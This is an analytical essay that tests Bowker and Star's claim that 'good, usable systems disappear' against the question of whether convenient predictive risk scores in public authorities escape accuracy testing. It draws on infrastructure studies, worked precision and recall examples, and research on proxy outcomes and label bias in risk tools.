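# Bowker and Star's "good, usable systems": how convenient automated prediction escapes testing in public authorities

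## What Bowker and Star said, and the claim drawn from it

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) examines how institutions sort people and things into categories, and how this affects the people sorted. Star (1954–2010) was an American sociologist. Bowker, her husband and frequent co-author, studies databases and standards and the values that designers build into them. The book has four main cases, none of which is about software that makes predictions. The first is the International Classification of Diseases, the list of illnesses and causes of death that the World Health Organization and its predecessors have revised roughly every ten years since the 1890s. The second is the tuberculosis sanatorium, where staff used test results to decide how much freedom patients had and when they could go home. The third is South Africa under apartheid, where over 100,000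 people appealed against the race the state had assigned to them, most of them without success. The fourth is a group of nursing researchers in Iowa, who listed 336 nursing interventions so that hospital records would show work that had previously been hidden in the room charge.

The first chapter opens with the remark that good systems tend to disappear. Others could extend this to the scores and flags that police forces, councils and benefit offices now use, and claim that officials stop noticing a predictive system if it is easy to use, until eventually nobody asks whether its predictions are right. Bowker and Star did not write this. It may well be true of some authorities, but getting from their remark to this claim takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

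### The sentence and its setting

Bowker and Star's remark has two versions. The printed one, on the first page of the chapter *Some Tricks of the Trade in Analyzing Classification*, is "Good, usable systems disappear almost by definition." The draft they put on the web has "Really good, usable systems disappear, almost by definition." The draft is perhaps slightly narrower, since it covers only really good systems, but no argument depends on the difference.

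In both versions, Bowker and Star go on to write, "The easier they are to use, the harder they are to see." They add that larger systems are usually harder to see too. Their example is a reading lamp. People who switch one on rarely think about the databases, standards and instruction manuals behind it, and still less about the politics of the electric grid, unless they are electricians or building inspectors.

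Just before this passage, Bowker and Star write, "Information infrastructure is a tricky thing to analyze." They are warning other researchers that they have to notice the systems an office or a hospital depends on before they can study them, and that the better those systems work, the harder they are to notice. The rest of the chapter offers ways to notice them, under the heading of infrastructural inversion, Bowker's name for deliberately bringing background arrangements to the front.

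In the passage, Bowker and Star don't discuss whether a system's results are correct. Elsewhere in the book they do worry about bad records, noting for instance that autopsy findings often differ from the cause of death on the certificate. But that problem comes from a form that has too many options and that most doctors find boring and unimportant, which is close to the opposite of a convenient system.

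Bowker and Star add a qualification a little further down the same page: "Infrastructures are never transparent for everyone." By "transparent" they mean unnoticed, which is nearly the opposite of what people who call for "algorithmic transparency" mean, a system that outsiders can inspect. They also repeat a point from Star's earlier work with Karen Ruhleder, that one person's infrastructure may be another's barrier. So it makes little sense to call a system invisible without saying to whom. A caseworker may have stopped noticing a risk score that an analyst in the same office repairs every week. A family with a high score has every reason to notice it, if anyone tells them about it.

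Household wiring is about as invisible to residents as infrastructure can be, yet building inspectors check it. A system can therefore go unnoticed by its users and still be regularly tested by specialists. Anyone who argues that predictive systems go untested because their users don't notice them has to explain why these systems have no inspector.

"Almost by definition" also limits how much the sentence can support. Part of what people mean by "usable" is that they don't have to keep thinking about the system, so to that extent its disappearance follows from the meaning of the word and is not an empirical finding. Star used nearly the same phrase elsewhere, in a passage quoted in *"I" and the invisibility of infrastructure*: "Good infrastructure is by definition invisible." She presents this as the commonsense notion she had when she began to study interdisciplinary computer systems. The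 remark about ease, by contrast, could turn out to be false. It claims that systems become less visible as they become easier to use, and the support for it on that page is the example of the lamp.

### What it means for a predictive system to be right

Bowker and Star use "infrastructure" to mean whatever people rely on in the background to do other work, including pipes, cables, databases, forms, categories and standards. They define a classification system as a set of boxes, "metaphorical or literal", into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. Ideally, the boxes follow one consistent principle, never overlap and leave nothing out. Bowker and Star add that no working system they have looked at meets these requirements.

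A predictive system is software that estimates something not yet known about a person, place or case. An output is a single estimate shown to an official, usually a score or a flag. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024) uses a wider term, "automated decision system", for any computer system or algorithm that helps or replaces human decision making, which would include a program that only calculates a pension. The term "AI" is wider still. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide systems called AI into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. People write the decision rules of a hand-coded system, while a black-box model learns its rules from data, in a form that even experts struggle to read. They reviewed recent, highly cited research on public administration and found that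 31% of the papers used one kind of system to motivate their work but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. It is easy to make the same mistake here by treating a finding about a fixed eligibility rule as strong evidence about a learned risk score.

New York City's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, has used a risk score produced by machine learning since 2018. According to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a sharply critical article that draws on an investigation by The Markup, the model uses 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood. It was built from cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The agency now has six such algorithms.

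To see how anyone could check whether a system like this is right, suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims in a year, and 200 of them contain a serious error. The software flags 400 claims for review, and 120 of those turn out to contain a serious error.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases in which the flag was right: 120 out of 400, or 30%.
- **Recall** is the share of all the true cases that the system flagged: 120 out of 200, or 60%.

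It is easy to do well on either recall or precision alone. A system that flags every claim has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. Accuracy, the share of all claims that a system sorts correctly, is a more familiar measure but a poor guide when true cases are rare. The example system above sorts 9,640 of 10,000 claims correctly, or 96.4%, but a system that never flagged anything would get 98%.

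An official who opens a flagged claim, rings the claimant and compares the payslips is checking one output. Testing, by contrast, means measuring how often the system is right on a set of cases whose outcomes the authority knows. If she checked all 400 flags carefully and somebody kept a tally, the office would learn the system's precision. It would still know nothing about the 80 faulty claims the software missed, because they never reach her desk. To estimate recall, the office would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. That is tedious and looks wasteful while it's going on, since only about four claims in a sample of 500 would be faulty.

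The New York agency's public position shows how easily the two are confused. According to Defector, the agency sees no need for public oversight of its algorithms because they only put cases in order for staff to review and do not make final decisions. The agency is treating staff review as a reason to do without outside scrutiny of the system. But a reviewer who reads the cases at the top of the pile can much more easily spot a family whose score is too high than a child whose score is too low.

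### The extended claim in four links

With these terms in hand, it is possible to spell out the argument from convenience to untested predictions.

1. An easy system drops out of its users' attention.
2. Officials who no longer attend to the system check its single outputs less.
3. Wrong outputs look much like right ones, so errors do not bring the system back to anyone's notice.
4. The authority does not test the system as a whole.

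The 1999 text supports only the claim about attention, and it fits even that claim less closely than it seems to. In the lamp example, the reader still sees the light, which is what they wanted, but stops noticing everything behind the lamp. A risk score is more like the light than the grid, because officials look straight at it. They might stop noticing how the score was produced: which old cases the developers used, which recorded event they chose to predict, and where someone set the threshold for a flag. The plausible version of the claim about attention is therefore that officials see the score and lose sight of the system. That is still worrying, and perhaps worse than forgetting about the score as well.

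Late in the book, Bowker and Star argue that once a classification has become established as invisible infrastructure, the public in effect loses its part in making policy. This is closer to the claim that authorities don't test, but the loss they describe is of a say over the categories, and they don't discuss error rates there. They also don't want everything made visible, and they regard black boxes as necessary and not always harmful.

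The remaining links in the argument belong to other fields. Psychologists can test by experiment whether officials check less when a tool is convenient. Whether errors look like successes depends on what the system predicts and whether anyone ever learns the truth. Whether an authority tests a system depends on money, legal duties, contracts and records. This is the weakest link, because an authority may leave a system untested for reasons that have nothing to do with convenience. Even if every caseworker complains about a slow, clumsy program, the authority can't measure how often it is right without records of how its cases turned out. Finding easy systems that no one has tested is therefore not enough to show that ease of use explains the lack of testing. One would also want to know whether clumsy systems are tested more often.

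### Who draws the inference

Different writers make different steps of this argument. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala come close to the first step in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, their editorial to a journal issue on algorithmic systems in the public sector. They start from Star's work on failure and write that "[b]reakdown brings invisible things to attention." They reason that if failures expose what a working system hides, researchers can learn a good deal about a public body by watching what breaks, who mends it and who bears the consequences. They do not argue that systems that run smoothly go untested. They seem to doubt that algorithmic systems run smoothly to begin with, since they describe such systems as never quite finished and in constant need of fixing.

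Two of the studies they introduce differ on whether people stay aware of a system that works badly. Marja Alastalo and Iiris Lehto followed a software robot that validates data in Finnish primary healthcare, and found it neither properly working nor properly broken. People who have to help it along every day remain aware of it. Kevin Carillon observed a public-service media organisation whose recommender system kept breaking down. Each breakdown made people notice the system, and each repair let it fade from notice again without fixing the cause, a practice Carillon calls "patching". This suggests that people can notice a system repeatedly without ever seriously examining it, so breakdowns may not be a substitute for tests.

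*Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) cites Bowker and Star and applies their idea of invisibility to what it calls System 0, a layer of AI and technical standards that supports and constrains people's thinking without their noticing. Citing work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford on algorithmic transparency, the paper describes a tension between this invisibility and demands for democratic oversight. This conclusion concerns AI in general, and oversight is broader than testing, since a committee can oversee a system for years without anyone measuring its recall.

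Vagle (2026) raises a related worry from law in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, which discusses police use of AI in terms of agnotology, the study of how ignorance comes about, and "cognitive surrender", in which people let a machine's answer replace their own reasoning. These terms fit the claim that officials check less, but they don't require anything to disappear, because an officer can surrender her judgement to a tool that she looks at and thinks about all day.

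*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, gives some direct evidence that bad systems last a long time. Many harmful algorithms ran for months or years before the public learned of them. Algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that governments and other organisations used on people who might not know about them, and stand-alone products were easier to drop than algorithms that had become part of a bureaucratic process. When courts ruled against software that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to scramble for a replacement. These findings partly support the extended claim. But the people who were unaware in these cases were mostly the public and the subjects of the decisions, who had never heard of the system. Ease of use can explain why people grow used to a system, but not why they have never heard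 of it.

Not all systems stay out of sight. Carnegie UK found 61 cases across Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States in which automated decision projects in public services stopped, either permanently or temporarily. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many projects continued, but these cases rule out the strongest version of the claim, that a convenient system stays out of sight forever.

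The premise can also lead to a different conclusion. *Libraries, Digital Libraries, and Data* (2025) starts from the same notion of infrastructure that is invisible until it breaks, but applies it to funding. A library that serves its readers so well that they forget about it gets no credit for the labour and expertise involved, which is dangerous when budgets shrink. That argument does not involve accuracy. So "good systems disappear" does not by itself establish the conclusion about untested predictions, which also requires the other premises.

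*Machine Learning practices and infrastructures* (2023) recounts that the anthropologist Brian Larkin disagrees with Star's description of infrastructure as invisible. He treats invisibility as one way infrastructure can be made to appear, and holds that appearances may serve interests the builders have not declared. Jenna Burrell similarly criticizes people who call algorithms "opaque" as if that were simply a fact about the mathematics. Larkin's objection has some force in New York, where city law requires yearly disclosures about AI. Defector reports that the child-welfare agency's entries leave out detailed information about the training data and about how caseworkers use the scores. Caseworkers may well have stopped noticing the scores because they are convenient, but that doesn't explain why the agency left this information out.

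## How a working system drops out of view

Officials can stop noticing a risk score even if nobody has hidden it from them. The best-known account of how this happens is a list of the properties of infrastructure. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) gave eight. Bowker and Star's book and a later essay, *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice* (Star, 2002), include a ninth, but both credit the whole list to the 1996 study.

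Suppose a council's family services department buys software that estimates, for each family on file, the chance that a child will enter care within two years. The estimate appears on the first page of the family's file as a number from 0 to 100, and one family's number is 74.

### Which properties do the hiding

Five of the nine properties help explain why the caseworker who opens this file might not think about where the 74 came from.

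*Embeddedness* means that infrastructure sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies. The caseworker opens the file as she did before the council bought the software, and the model's prediction is there as a number between the address and the date of the last visit. She never opens a separate prediction program, so there is no moment in her day when she is plainly using a model.

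*Transparency* in use means that people do not have to reinvent or reassemble a system for each task. Choosing the records, starting the calculation and waiting for it to finish would at least remind the caseworker that the score is calculated from records. Because she does none of this, the score of 74 looks like one more fact about the family.

Infrastructure is also *learned as part of membership*. Newcomers and outsiders have to find out about it, and they come to take it for granted as they join the group. In her first week the caseworker asks what a 74 means, and a colleague tells her that anything over 70 gets a visit within five days. That is a good answer for practical purposes, but it leaves out how the software calculated the 74, and a year later she gives the same answer to the next recruit.

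The fourth is the *embodiment of standards*, meaning that infrastructure becomes transparent partly by connecting to other tools in a standard way. Schools send the council attendance codes and the police send incident codes. Because the codes are standard, the software can combine them without anyone in family services reading either source. The caseworker then sees one number that includes both a missed school day and a police visit.

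Infrastructure is built on an *installed base*, the systems already in place, and inherits its strengths and limits. Star and Ruhleder's example is optical fibre laid along old railway lines. The council's software draws on a database that the department designed years ago to record visits and pay for services, so it holds little about families who never asked for help or who paid for it privately. Nobody chose this gap when they built the score, so any account of how they built it is unlikely to include the gap.

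The other four properties explain less about why a system goes unnoticed. Infrastructure has *reach* beyond a single event or site. The housing team sees the 74 as well, and the number may stay on the family's record for years. Infrastructure also has *links with conventions of practice*, so the Monday meeting takes families in order of score, and caseworkers take more care over the fields that the software uses. It *becomes visible upon breakdown*. If the score fails to load, somebody rings the IT desk, but whether anyone notices a wrong score is a separate question. Ninth, people *fix it in modular increments*, because it is too large and layered for anyone to change from above all at once. Moving the threshold from 70 to 80 would mean new letters, a new agenda for the Monday meeting and probably a disagreement with the housing team. This helps explain why an old score can stay in use long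 after people begin to doubt it.

Star and Ruhleder did not measure how much each property contributes, and their list is not evidence that a caseworker with an embedded score knows less about it than one who has to look it up. They also warned, in a passage that later users of the list often leave out, that the common picture of infrastructure as something people build and that then sinks into an invisible background is "neither useful nor accurate" for understanding how technology relates to work. Their objection came from studying a system that never faded into the background.

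### The Worm Community System

In the early 1990s a team based at the University of Arizona built the Worm Community System, software for biologists who study a tiny worm called *C. elegans*. By 1994 there were about 1,400 of these biologists in some 120 laboratories, and they were proud of how readily they shared results. The system was supposed to keep them close-knit as the field grew. It gave them a genetic map, pictures of the worm's anatomy, a directory of scientists, research notes and the field's newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, with links between much of the material.

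The designers worked closely with several biologists and built in many of their requests. Star and Ruhleder joined the project as ethnographers, visited 25 laboratories over three years and interviewed more than 100 biologists. Most said they liked the system and praised its ease of use, but most of them never signed on.

Users at conference demonstrations found the program fairly easy and intuitive, but they had trouble getting access to it in their own laboratories. It ran under UNIX, which the designers knew well but most biologists avoided because they worked on Macs. One graduate student described a colleague who had needed three months to get something to print. When the student asked his campus computer centre for help with the installation, the staff more or less told him to find someone who knew UNIX and buy that person a pizza. Another laboratory could use the system only in the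 evenings and at weekends, on a machine upstairs that belonged to a group working on plants.

More money alone would not have solved this. One of the poorest laboratories, still running outdated IBM computers, used the system actively because its head enjoyed tinkering. The richest had a large grant to connect all of biology on its campus but could not run the system because it was waiting for network cabling and workstations. Star and Ruhleder argue that designers and biologists were often talking at different levels, an idea they take from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Designers considered "FTP the file down" (copy it over the network) a simple instruction, but a biologist first had to find out what FTP was, which machine could do it and whom to ask.

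Some of the designers' improvements also conflicted with the way biologists worked. The team thought it would be easy to update the *Gazette* continuously. Several biologists objected because they relied on the deadlines to know when to write and when to read, and one said a constantly changing newsletter would leave nothing to cite. Many biologists cared less about elaborate links than about printing part of the genetic map and pinning it up by the bench.

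Meanwhile, many biologists turned to Gopher and Mosaic, early tools for finding and reading material on the internet. These did less than the Worm Community System and were poor at searching, but they ran on the machines biologists already had, and campus support staff knew them. A few laboratories came to rely on the Worm Community System, but for most of the field, Gopher and Mosaic became the infrastructure.

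The biologists found the program easy to use, but it stayed in view because of the machine, the network and the support it needed. This is some evidence against the idea that ease of use makes a system disappear. It comes from only one project in one field, however, and the Web might have overtaken the custom system even if it had been simple to install.

The researchers also met people who believed they were users but weren't. One researcher spent almost a week in a large city looking for anyone who actually used the system. Everyone she asked knew of somebody in another laboratory who did, but she concluded that nobody did, though they all meant to start soon. Star later recalled that some biologists showed the evaluators one system and then went back to their familiar tools for routine work. An authority could make the same mistake about a risk score. A caseworker who never mentions a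 score of 74 may depend on it completely, or she may have stopped reading the scores in her second month. Only the first case is invisibility in Bowker and Star's sense, and the authority might not be able to tell the two apart from a staff survey.

### One score, three people

Star and Ruhleder's point about barriers follows from their definition of infrastructure as a relation between a system and the people who organise their work around it. They therefore ask *when* something is infrastructure, and for whom. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but to a plumber it is something to work on. Web graphics that help most people are an obstacle to a blind person, which Star later called a brick wall.

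The score is infrastructure for the caseworker, at least once she has learned the office rules. The data scientist who maintains it works with it all day, and she knows that the school data arrives late and that the software handles large families badly. But she has infrastructure of her own. She may take the field that records whether a child entered care as given, although every entry in it began as a decision by people like the caseworker. A specialist can therefore look at the system every day without anyone examining all of it.

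The family with the score of 74 experiences it as a knock on the door, or perhaps as a refusal from the housing team, and may never learn that a score was involved. The brick wall is a slightly misleading image here, because someone who walks into a wall at least knows it's there. The worm study is also an imperfect guide to the family's position, because its biologists were trying to get into the system and used something else when they couldn't, while a family can't choose a different score.

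### Heidegger, Weiser and Latour

Three other writers offer accounts of disappearance that people often run together with Star's. They disagree about what disappears and why.

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger describes a carpenter hammering. While the work goes well, the carpenter attends to what he is making and hardly notices the hammer, which Heidegger calls "ready-to-hand". He notices it as an object if it breaks or goes missing. This inattention is part of skilled work and need not be negligence, since a carpenter who kept studying his hammer would be a poor carpenter. Similarly, a caseworker planning her week has good reason to think about the families rather than the software. But the carpenter can stop to examine his hammer and see more or less all there is to see, while a caseworker who stops to examine a score of 74 sees only the number.

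Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made disappearance a goal for designers. He wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." He traces this to human psychology, since people stop being aware of something once they have learned it well enough. Someone who glances at a street sign takes in the name without noticing that they are reading. *Weisers Ubicomp*, a German account of his programme, describes the purpose as freeing people's attention for one another and for the world around them. Weiser regards disappearance as an achievement, but Bowker and Star also see it as an obstacle that researchers have to overcome.

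Weiser's examples involve two different processes. Readers stop noticing a street sign through practice, and they can look at its letters again at any moment. Drivers overlook the twenty-two electric motors in the car he describes mainly because engineers have built them into the locks, the wipers and other parts. A risk score combines the two processes. The caseworker gets used to the number through practice, but the calculation was hidden from her from the start, so paying closer attention would not reveal it. Weiser says little about people for whom a technology fails to disappear. He looks forward to offices where doors open only to the right badge, which would make a door almost unnoticeable to the person wearing that badge but immediately obvious to everyone else.

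The French sociologist Bruno Latour treats this disappearance as collective. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he uses "blackboxing" for the way success makes technical work invisible. When a machine runs well, people need to attend only to its inputs and outputs, so its workings become more opaque as it succeeds. Even a model with simple, visible rules can become a black box in this sense. This can happen to a points system that fits on one sheet of paper if everyone adds up the points and nobody remembers why a missed appointment counts for three.

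Latour also offers a better account than Heidegger or Weiser of what people lose sight of. According to Star, *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour's earlier book with Steve Woolgar, traced how uncertainty and qualifications were gradually deleted from a laboratory's statements. Something similar could easily happen to the score. Suppose the developers' report gives an error rate and warns that the model does worse for families new to the area. The summary for managers keeps the error rate but drops the warning, and the case file has room only for the 74. This can happen without anyone lying or being careless. "Success" here means that other people have come to rely on the result, and a council can build its meetings, letters and budgets around a score without anyone having measured how often it is right.

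### Looking at the score all day

A system whose output an official reads forty times a day can still be invisible in the sense that Weiser (1994) applied to writing. In slides for a talk, he described writing as "Literally visible, effectively invisible". Readers see the words but attend to what they mean.

With a risk score, the caseworker also sees only the number, not the system that produced it. She can read a score of 74, act on it and even argue with it without learning how it was calculated. She cannot tell from the score how many families with scores in the seventies later had a child enter care.

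Some systems also show reasons for a score, such as "three missed school weeks" or "previous referral". These help the caseworker notice that a record is wrong or out of date. But the reasons are also outputs of the system, and they may show which records raised this family's score without showing whether such records reliably predicted what happened to other families.

The distinction between the output and the system matters when choosing a remedy. A council worried about invisibility might put the score in larger type, colour it red or make staff click to confirm that they have read it. These changes draw attention to the output, but a caseworker who looked at a score of 74 would still learn nothing about the system that produced it.

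### Infrastructure built to be seen

In *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, Brian Larkin (2013) complains that almost every study of infrastructure, including an earlier book of his own, repeats Star's statement that infrastructure is "by definition invisible". He finds the statement "flatly untenable" as a description of infrastructure in general, and sees invisibility as one extreme of a range that runs to grand spectacle.

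He gives good examples of governments and parties benefiting when people notice infrastructure. In Mongolia, people knew electricity as "Lenin's light". Residents of a Mumbai slum named their two water pipes after the political parties that had supplied them. When Indonesia launched its first satellite, President Suharto pressed a button disguised as a jewel on a ceremonial dagger.

Authorities advertise predictive systems too. When the police in Santa Cruz, California, began planning patrols with predictive software in 2011, the national press covered it and *Time* magazine listed it among the year's best inventions. The publicity also gave critics something to object to, and in 2020 the city council banned predictive policing. Pinch (2010), in *On making infrastructure visible*, describes more ordinary cases from his own experience of local politics, including disputes over traffic-calming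 measures. A speed bump can work exactly as planned and still dominate a council meeting.

Much of Larkin's attack, though, is on a position that Star did not hold. The sentence he quotes comes from a 1999 article, and in the 2002 essay Star calls the same commonsense notion "both too shallow and too absolute". She and Ruhleder had already rejected the picture of infrastructure sinking into the background in 1996. Larkin's remark that what is background for one person is another's daily concern is very close to their view. Some disagreement remains, since their list still refers to the "normally invisible quality of working infrastructure", and his examples count against the word "normally".

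The better reply distinguishes a system's output from the system itself. A launch shows the public that a predictive system exists and what its owners hope it will do, but seldom includes the error rate for families new to the area. Larkin himself observes that people see computers and not cables, light and not electricity. Publicity can even make the workings harder to see. *Lit up and left dark* (2018), which examines public WiFi projects in cities, cites earlier studies in which ideas about how people ought to use the internet helped to disguise the politics of its infrastructure. A system can be well known in a town and still go unnoticed by the caseworker who uses it, because she hears the mayor's speech and reads the case file on different days and for different purposes.

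Larkin's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that convenience explains why a system goes untested. He cites a study of housing for Aboriginal Australians in which builders installed pipes that weren't connected to a sewer. The pipes were no use to the residents, but they allowed officials to write reports and account for budgets. A predictive system might serve a similar purpose by showing inspectors or voters that a council is modern. The council would then have little reason to measure the system's precision, even if caseworkers found it awkward to use.

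### Truism or finding

Bowker and Star's "almost by definition" is true partly because of the word "usable". Star and Ruhleder also list transparency in use as one of the defining features of infrastructure, so saying that infrastructure is transparent to those who rely on it repeats part of the definition.

Whether a system has reached that state for particular people is an empirical question, and for the worm biologists the answer was no. Their case complicates Bowker and Star's remark that systems are harder to see the easier they are to use. If "easy" refers to the program on the screen, the Worm Community System is a counterexample, because its users found it easy and it never faded from view. The remark can still hold if ease also includes the installation, the network, the support desk and the fit with laboratory habits. But "easy to use" then means much the same as "already part of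 the background", which makes the remark nearly circular.

Bowker and Star's claim that easy-to-use systems are harder to see can be tested only if someone measures ease and visibility separately. A council could put the score on the first page of the file in some randomly chosen offices and behind a separate login in the others, giving all staff the same training. Six months later, it could ask caseworkers what event the score predicts, which records go into it and who sets the threshold. If those with the convenient version knew less, that would support the claim. If both groups knew equally little, the login would have taken up staff time without making the system more visible, and the council would have to examine its training or its contract with the supplier to find out why.

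## The hidden categories against which accuracy is measured

To test its score, the council could take the families it scored two years ago, look up which of their children have since entered care, and count how often a high score was right. The result would depend on both the score and the decisions behind the care records, and two children in equal danger may get different decisions in different offices.

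The people who test a predictive system may be as used to the categories in these records as caseworkers are to the score, so they may take the recorded outcomes on trust.

### Favourite causes of death

Bowker and Star's own example is the death certificate, which autopsies often contradict. A manual from 1927 listed some 8,300 terms for simultaneous causes of death, which allowed 34 million combinations. Full instructions for the certificate would have filled 61 volumes, which no doctor could have used in practice. Citing the French scholar Anne Fagot-Largeault, Bowker and Star report that doctors have favourite categories, which differ by region. Where the certificate is public, a doctor may also spare the family by recording a less stigmatised cause than syphilis or suicide.

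A later study, *Misclassification of causes of death among a small all-autopsied group* (McComish, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared death certificates with autopsy reports for 268 former nuclear workers in the United States. Everyone in the group had volunteered for an autopsy, so the sample was not limited to the suspicious or puzzling deaths that usually lead to one. The researchers checked only whether both documents put the death in the same broad chapter of the International Classification of Diseases, such as cancers or diseases of the circulation. The documents agreed in 74.6% of cases, and in 64.0% when the doctor who completed the certificate had not used the autopsy findings, as is usual. Almost all of the workers were white men, so the figures may not hold for other people, but earlier studies found agreement of roughly 50% to 80%.

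Totals can hide these errors. The certificates listed respiratory disease as the cause of 26 deaths and the autopsies found it in 19, but only 10 people were in both groups. A health department that wants a rough count might accept this, but a predictive system learns from the individual records, and 16 of the 26 certificates that listed respiratory disease were wrong.

New York City shows how local these habits can be. In 2003 its death rate from coronary heart disease was 1.7 times the national rate, although its residents smoked no more than other Americans and had no more high blood pressure. For *Overreporting of Deaths From Coronary Heart Disease in New York City Hospitals* (Agarwal, Norton and colleagues, 2010), doctors reviewed the hospital charts of 444 people without seeing the cause on the death certificate. For every coronary death the reviewers confirmed, the certificates recorded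 1.91. The figure ranged from 1.82 in neighbourhoods with low coronary death rates to 2.79 in those with high rates. The city's burial desk used to reject badly completed certificates, and the researchers suggest that doctors may have learned to write a common cause that the desk would accept. The true excess may be smaller, because reviewers answered "no" when they were unsure, and a looser definition of coronary death lowered the ratio to 1.37.

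In 2009 the city trained staff at the eight hospitals that reported the highest shares of heart disease deaths. Al-Samarrai, Madsen and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of a Hospital-Level Intervention to Reduce Heart Disease Overreporting*, found that heart disease fell from 69% of reported deaths at these hospitals to 32% within a year. The share had stayed between 60% and 71% since 2000, and it barely changed at the city's other hospitals. A program that predicted heart disease for every death at the eight hospitals would have been 69% accurate against the certificates in early 2009 and 32% accurate a year later, almost entirely because doctors filled in the form differently. The later certificates were not necessarily right either. Reported deaths from influenza and pneumonia nearly tripled at these hospitals, and a separate city investigation found that 40% of the deaths it examined under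 that heading had other causes.

### Precision without validity

Bowker and Star write that death certificates, once added up, are a case of "the substitution of precision for validity", a phrase they take from Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins. "Precision" here means exactness, not the statistical measure. A bathroom scale that shows weight to the nearest gram but always reads four kilos too high gives precise readings that aren't valid.

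Kirk and Kutchins's book *The Selling of DSM* starts from the fact that the main justification for the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric diagnostic manual was reliability, meaning that different clinicians would more often give the same patient the same diagnosis. But two clinicians who agree on a diagnosis can both be wrong.

Bowker and Star use the phrase mainly for moral disagreements that a form conceals. One statistical committee had to define when life begins, and it used the number of attempted breaths and the weight of the fetus or infant. Such a rule lets officials count live births consistently, but it does not settle when life begins, and someone who reads only the totals would not know that people disagreed. Bowker and Star were not discussing tests of predictive systems here, but the warning readily applies to them. An authority can calculate recall to a tenth of a percentage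 point using a recorded outcome that poorly reflects what it wanted to predict.

### Arrests, substantiated reports and corrected claims

Authorities often have no direct record of what they want to predict, so they use a proxy outcome. They count an arrest as an offence, a substantiated report as child abuse, and a corrected claim as benefit fraud. Each of these records something officials did. Police never hear about many offences, and they sometimes arrest the wrong person. Investigators substantiate a report when they find enough evidence, which depends partly on how much time they have to look. Benefits offices correct honest mistakes as well as fraud.

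*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes software that copies people's past judgements from software that learns to predict an outcome. This distinction can be less clear when the outcome is a proxy. A model trained on substantiated reports of abuse appears to predict abuse, but it also learns what past investigators found convincing. If they were slow to believe reports about well-off families, a model that repeats their mistake will do well when the authority tests it against their records.

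A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. The East and West offices of a benefits agency each handle 5,000 claims a year, of which 100 are fraudulent. East checks payslips for most claims and corrects 180 claims, 80 for fraud and 100 for honest mistakes. West is short of staff, acts only on tip-offs and corrects 20 claims, all for fraud. The agency trains a model on past corrections, most of which came from East, and the model flags 200 claims, all from East. East's staff, who haven't seen the flags, correct 160 of the flagged claims, but only 70 of the 200 are fraudulent.

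| | Tested against corrected claims | Tested against fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 160 of 200 (80%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Recall, both offices | 160 of 200 (80%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Recall, West only | 0 of 20 | 0 of 100 |

The agency would see only the middle column, because nobody recorded the 80 frauds that West missed. If it separated the results by office, it would see that the model flagged nothing in West, but the model would appear to have missed 20 frauds there instead of 100. Testing the model on ten times as many claims would narrow the margin of error around 80% but would not bring the figure closer to 35%.

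Someone who knew that West was short of staff might guess what had happened. Yeung and Harkens (2023) argue in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* that developers usually leave such knowledge out. They describe a "contextual detachment mindset", in which developers treat the circumstances behind the data as irrelevant noise.

### Estimating the error in risk tools

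Testing against a proxy can also lead developers to choose the worse of two models. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares a model that predicts future arrests from past arrests with one that also uses the person's neighbourhood. In the paper's simulation, adding the neighbourhood improved predictions of arrest. But it worsened predictions of offending when the neighbourhood had little to do with people's behaviour and mostly affected whether police arrested them.

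Suppose two people have three past arrests each, but only one lives where police patrol heavily. It takes fewer offences to collect three arrests there, so that person has probably offended less and is less likely to offend again. The model still gives that person the higher score, because heavy patrols make another arrest more likely. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that developers should leave out a piece of information if, among people whose other inputs to the model are the same, it goes with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. Developers can seldom check this, because they have no record of offending. Even when the researchers used 25,918 real felony cases from an American county, they had to simulate the offences, so their work shows how the mistake can happen but not how often it does.

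The error can also pass from one system to another. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article that uses the same neighbourhood example, points out that a court may wrongly detain someone partly because the local police rely on software with its own inaccurate measure of violent crime.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate the size of the error in four risk scores already in use, including a reconviction scale from England and Wales. They calculated the scores for a random sample of 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, then compared Black and White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. On average, Black people scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each score's full range. Someone who treated arrests as a fair record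 of offending might conclude that the tools were only slightly biased.

The researchers then estimated how many offences were missing from the records. They used national surveys in which people report their own drug use and drink-driving, and victims report crimes such as assault and robbery, to work out how often an offence leads to an arrest in each demographic group. They then divided each group's number of arrests by that rate. If a group has 50 arrests for some offence and one offence in five leads to an arrest, the group committed about 250 offences, 200 of which are missing. After allowing for offences by people who had never been in the arrest records, the researchers spread the missing offences across the sample and matched people again. The gap between Black and White people grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 percentage points.

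These figures are rough because the surveys cover the whole country, not just Harris County, and nobody knows who committed the missing offences. The study also measures unequal scoring rather than precision or recall. Still, it gives good reason to doubt a finding of fairness that rests on arrests alone.

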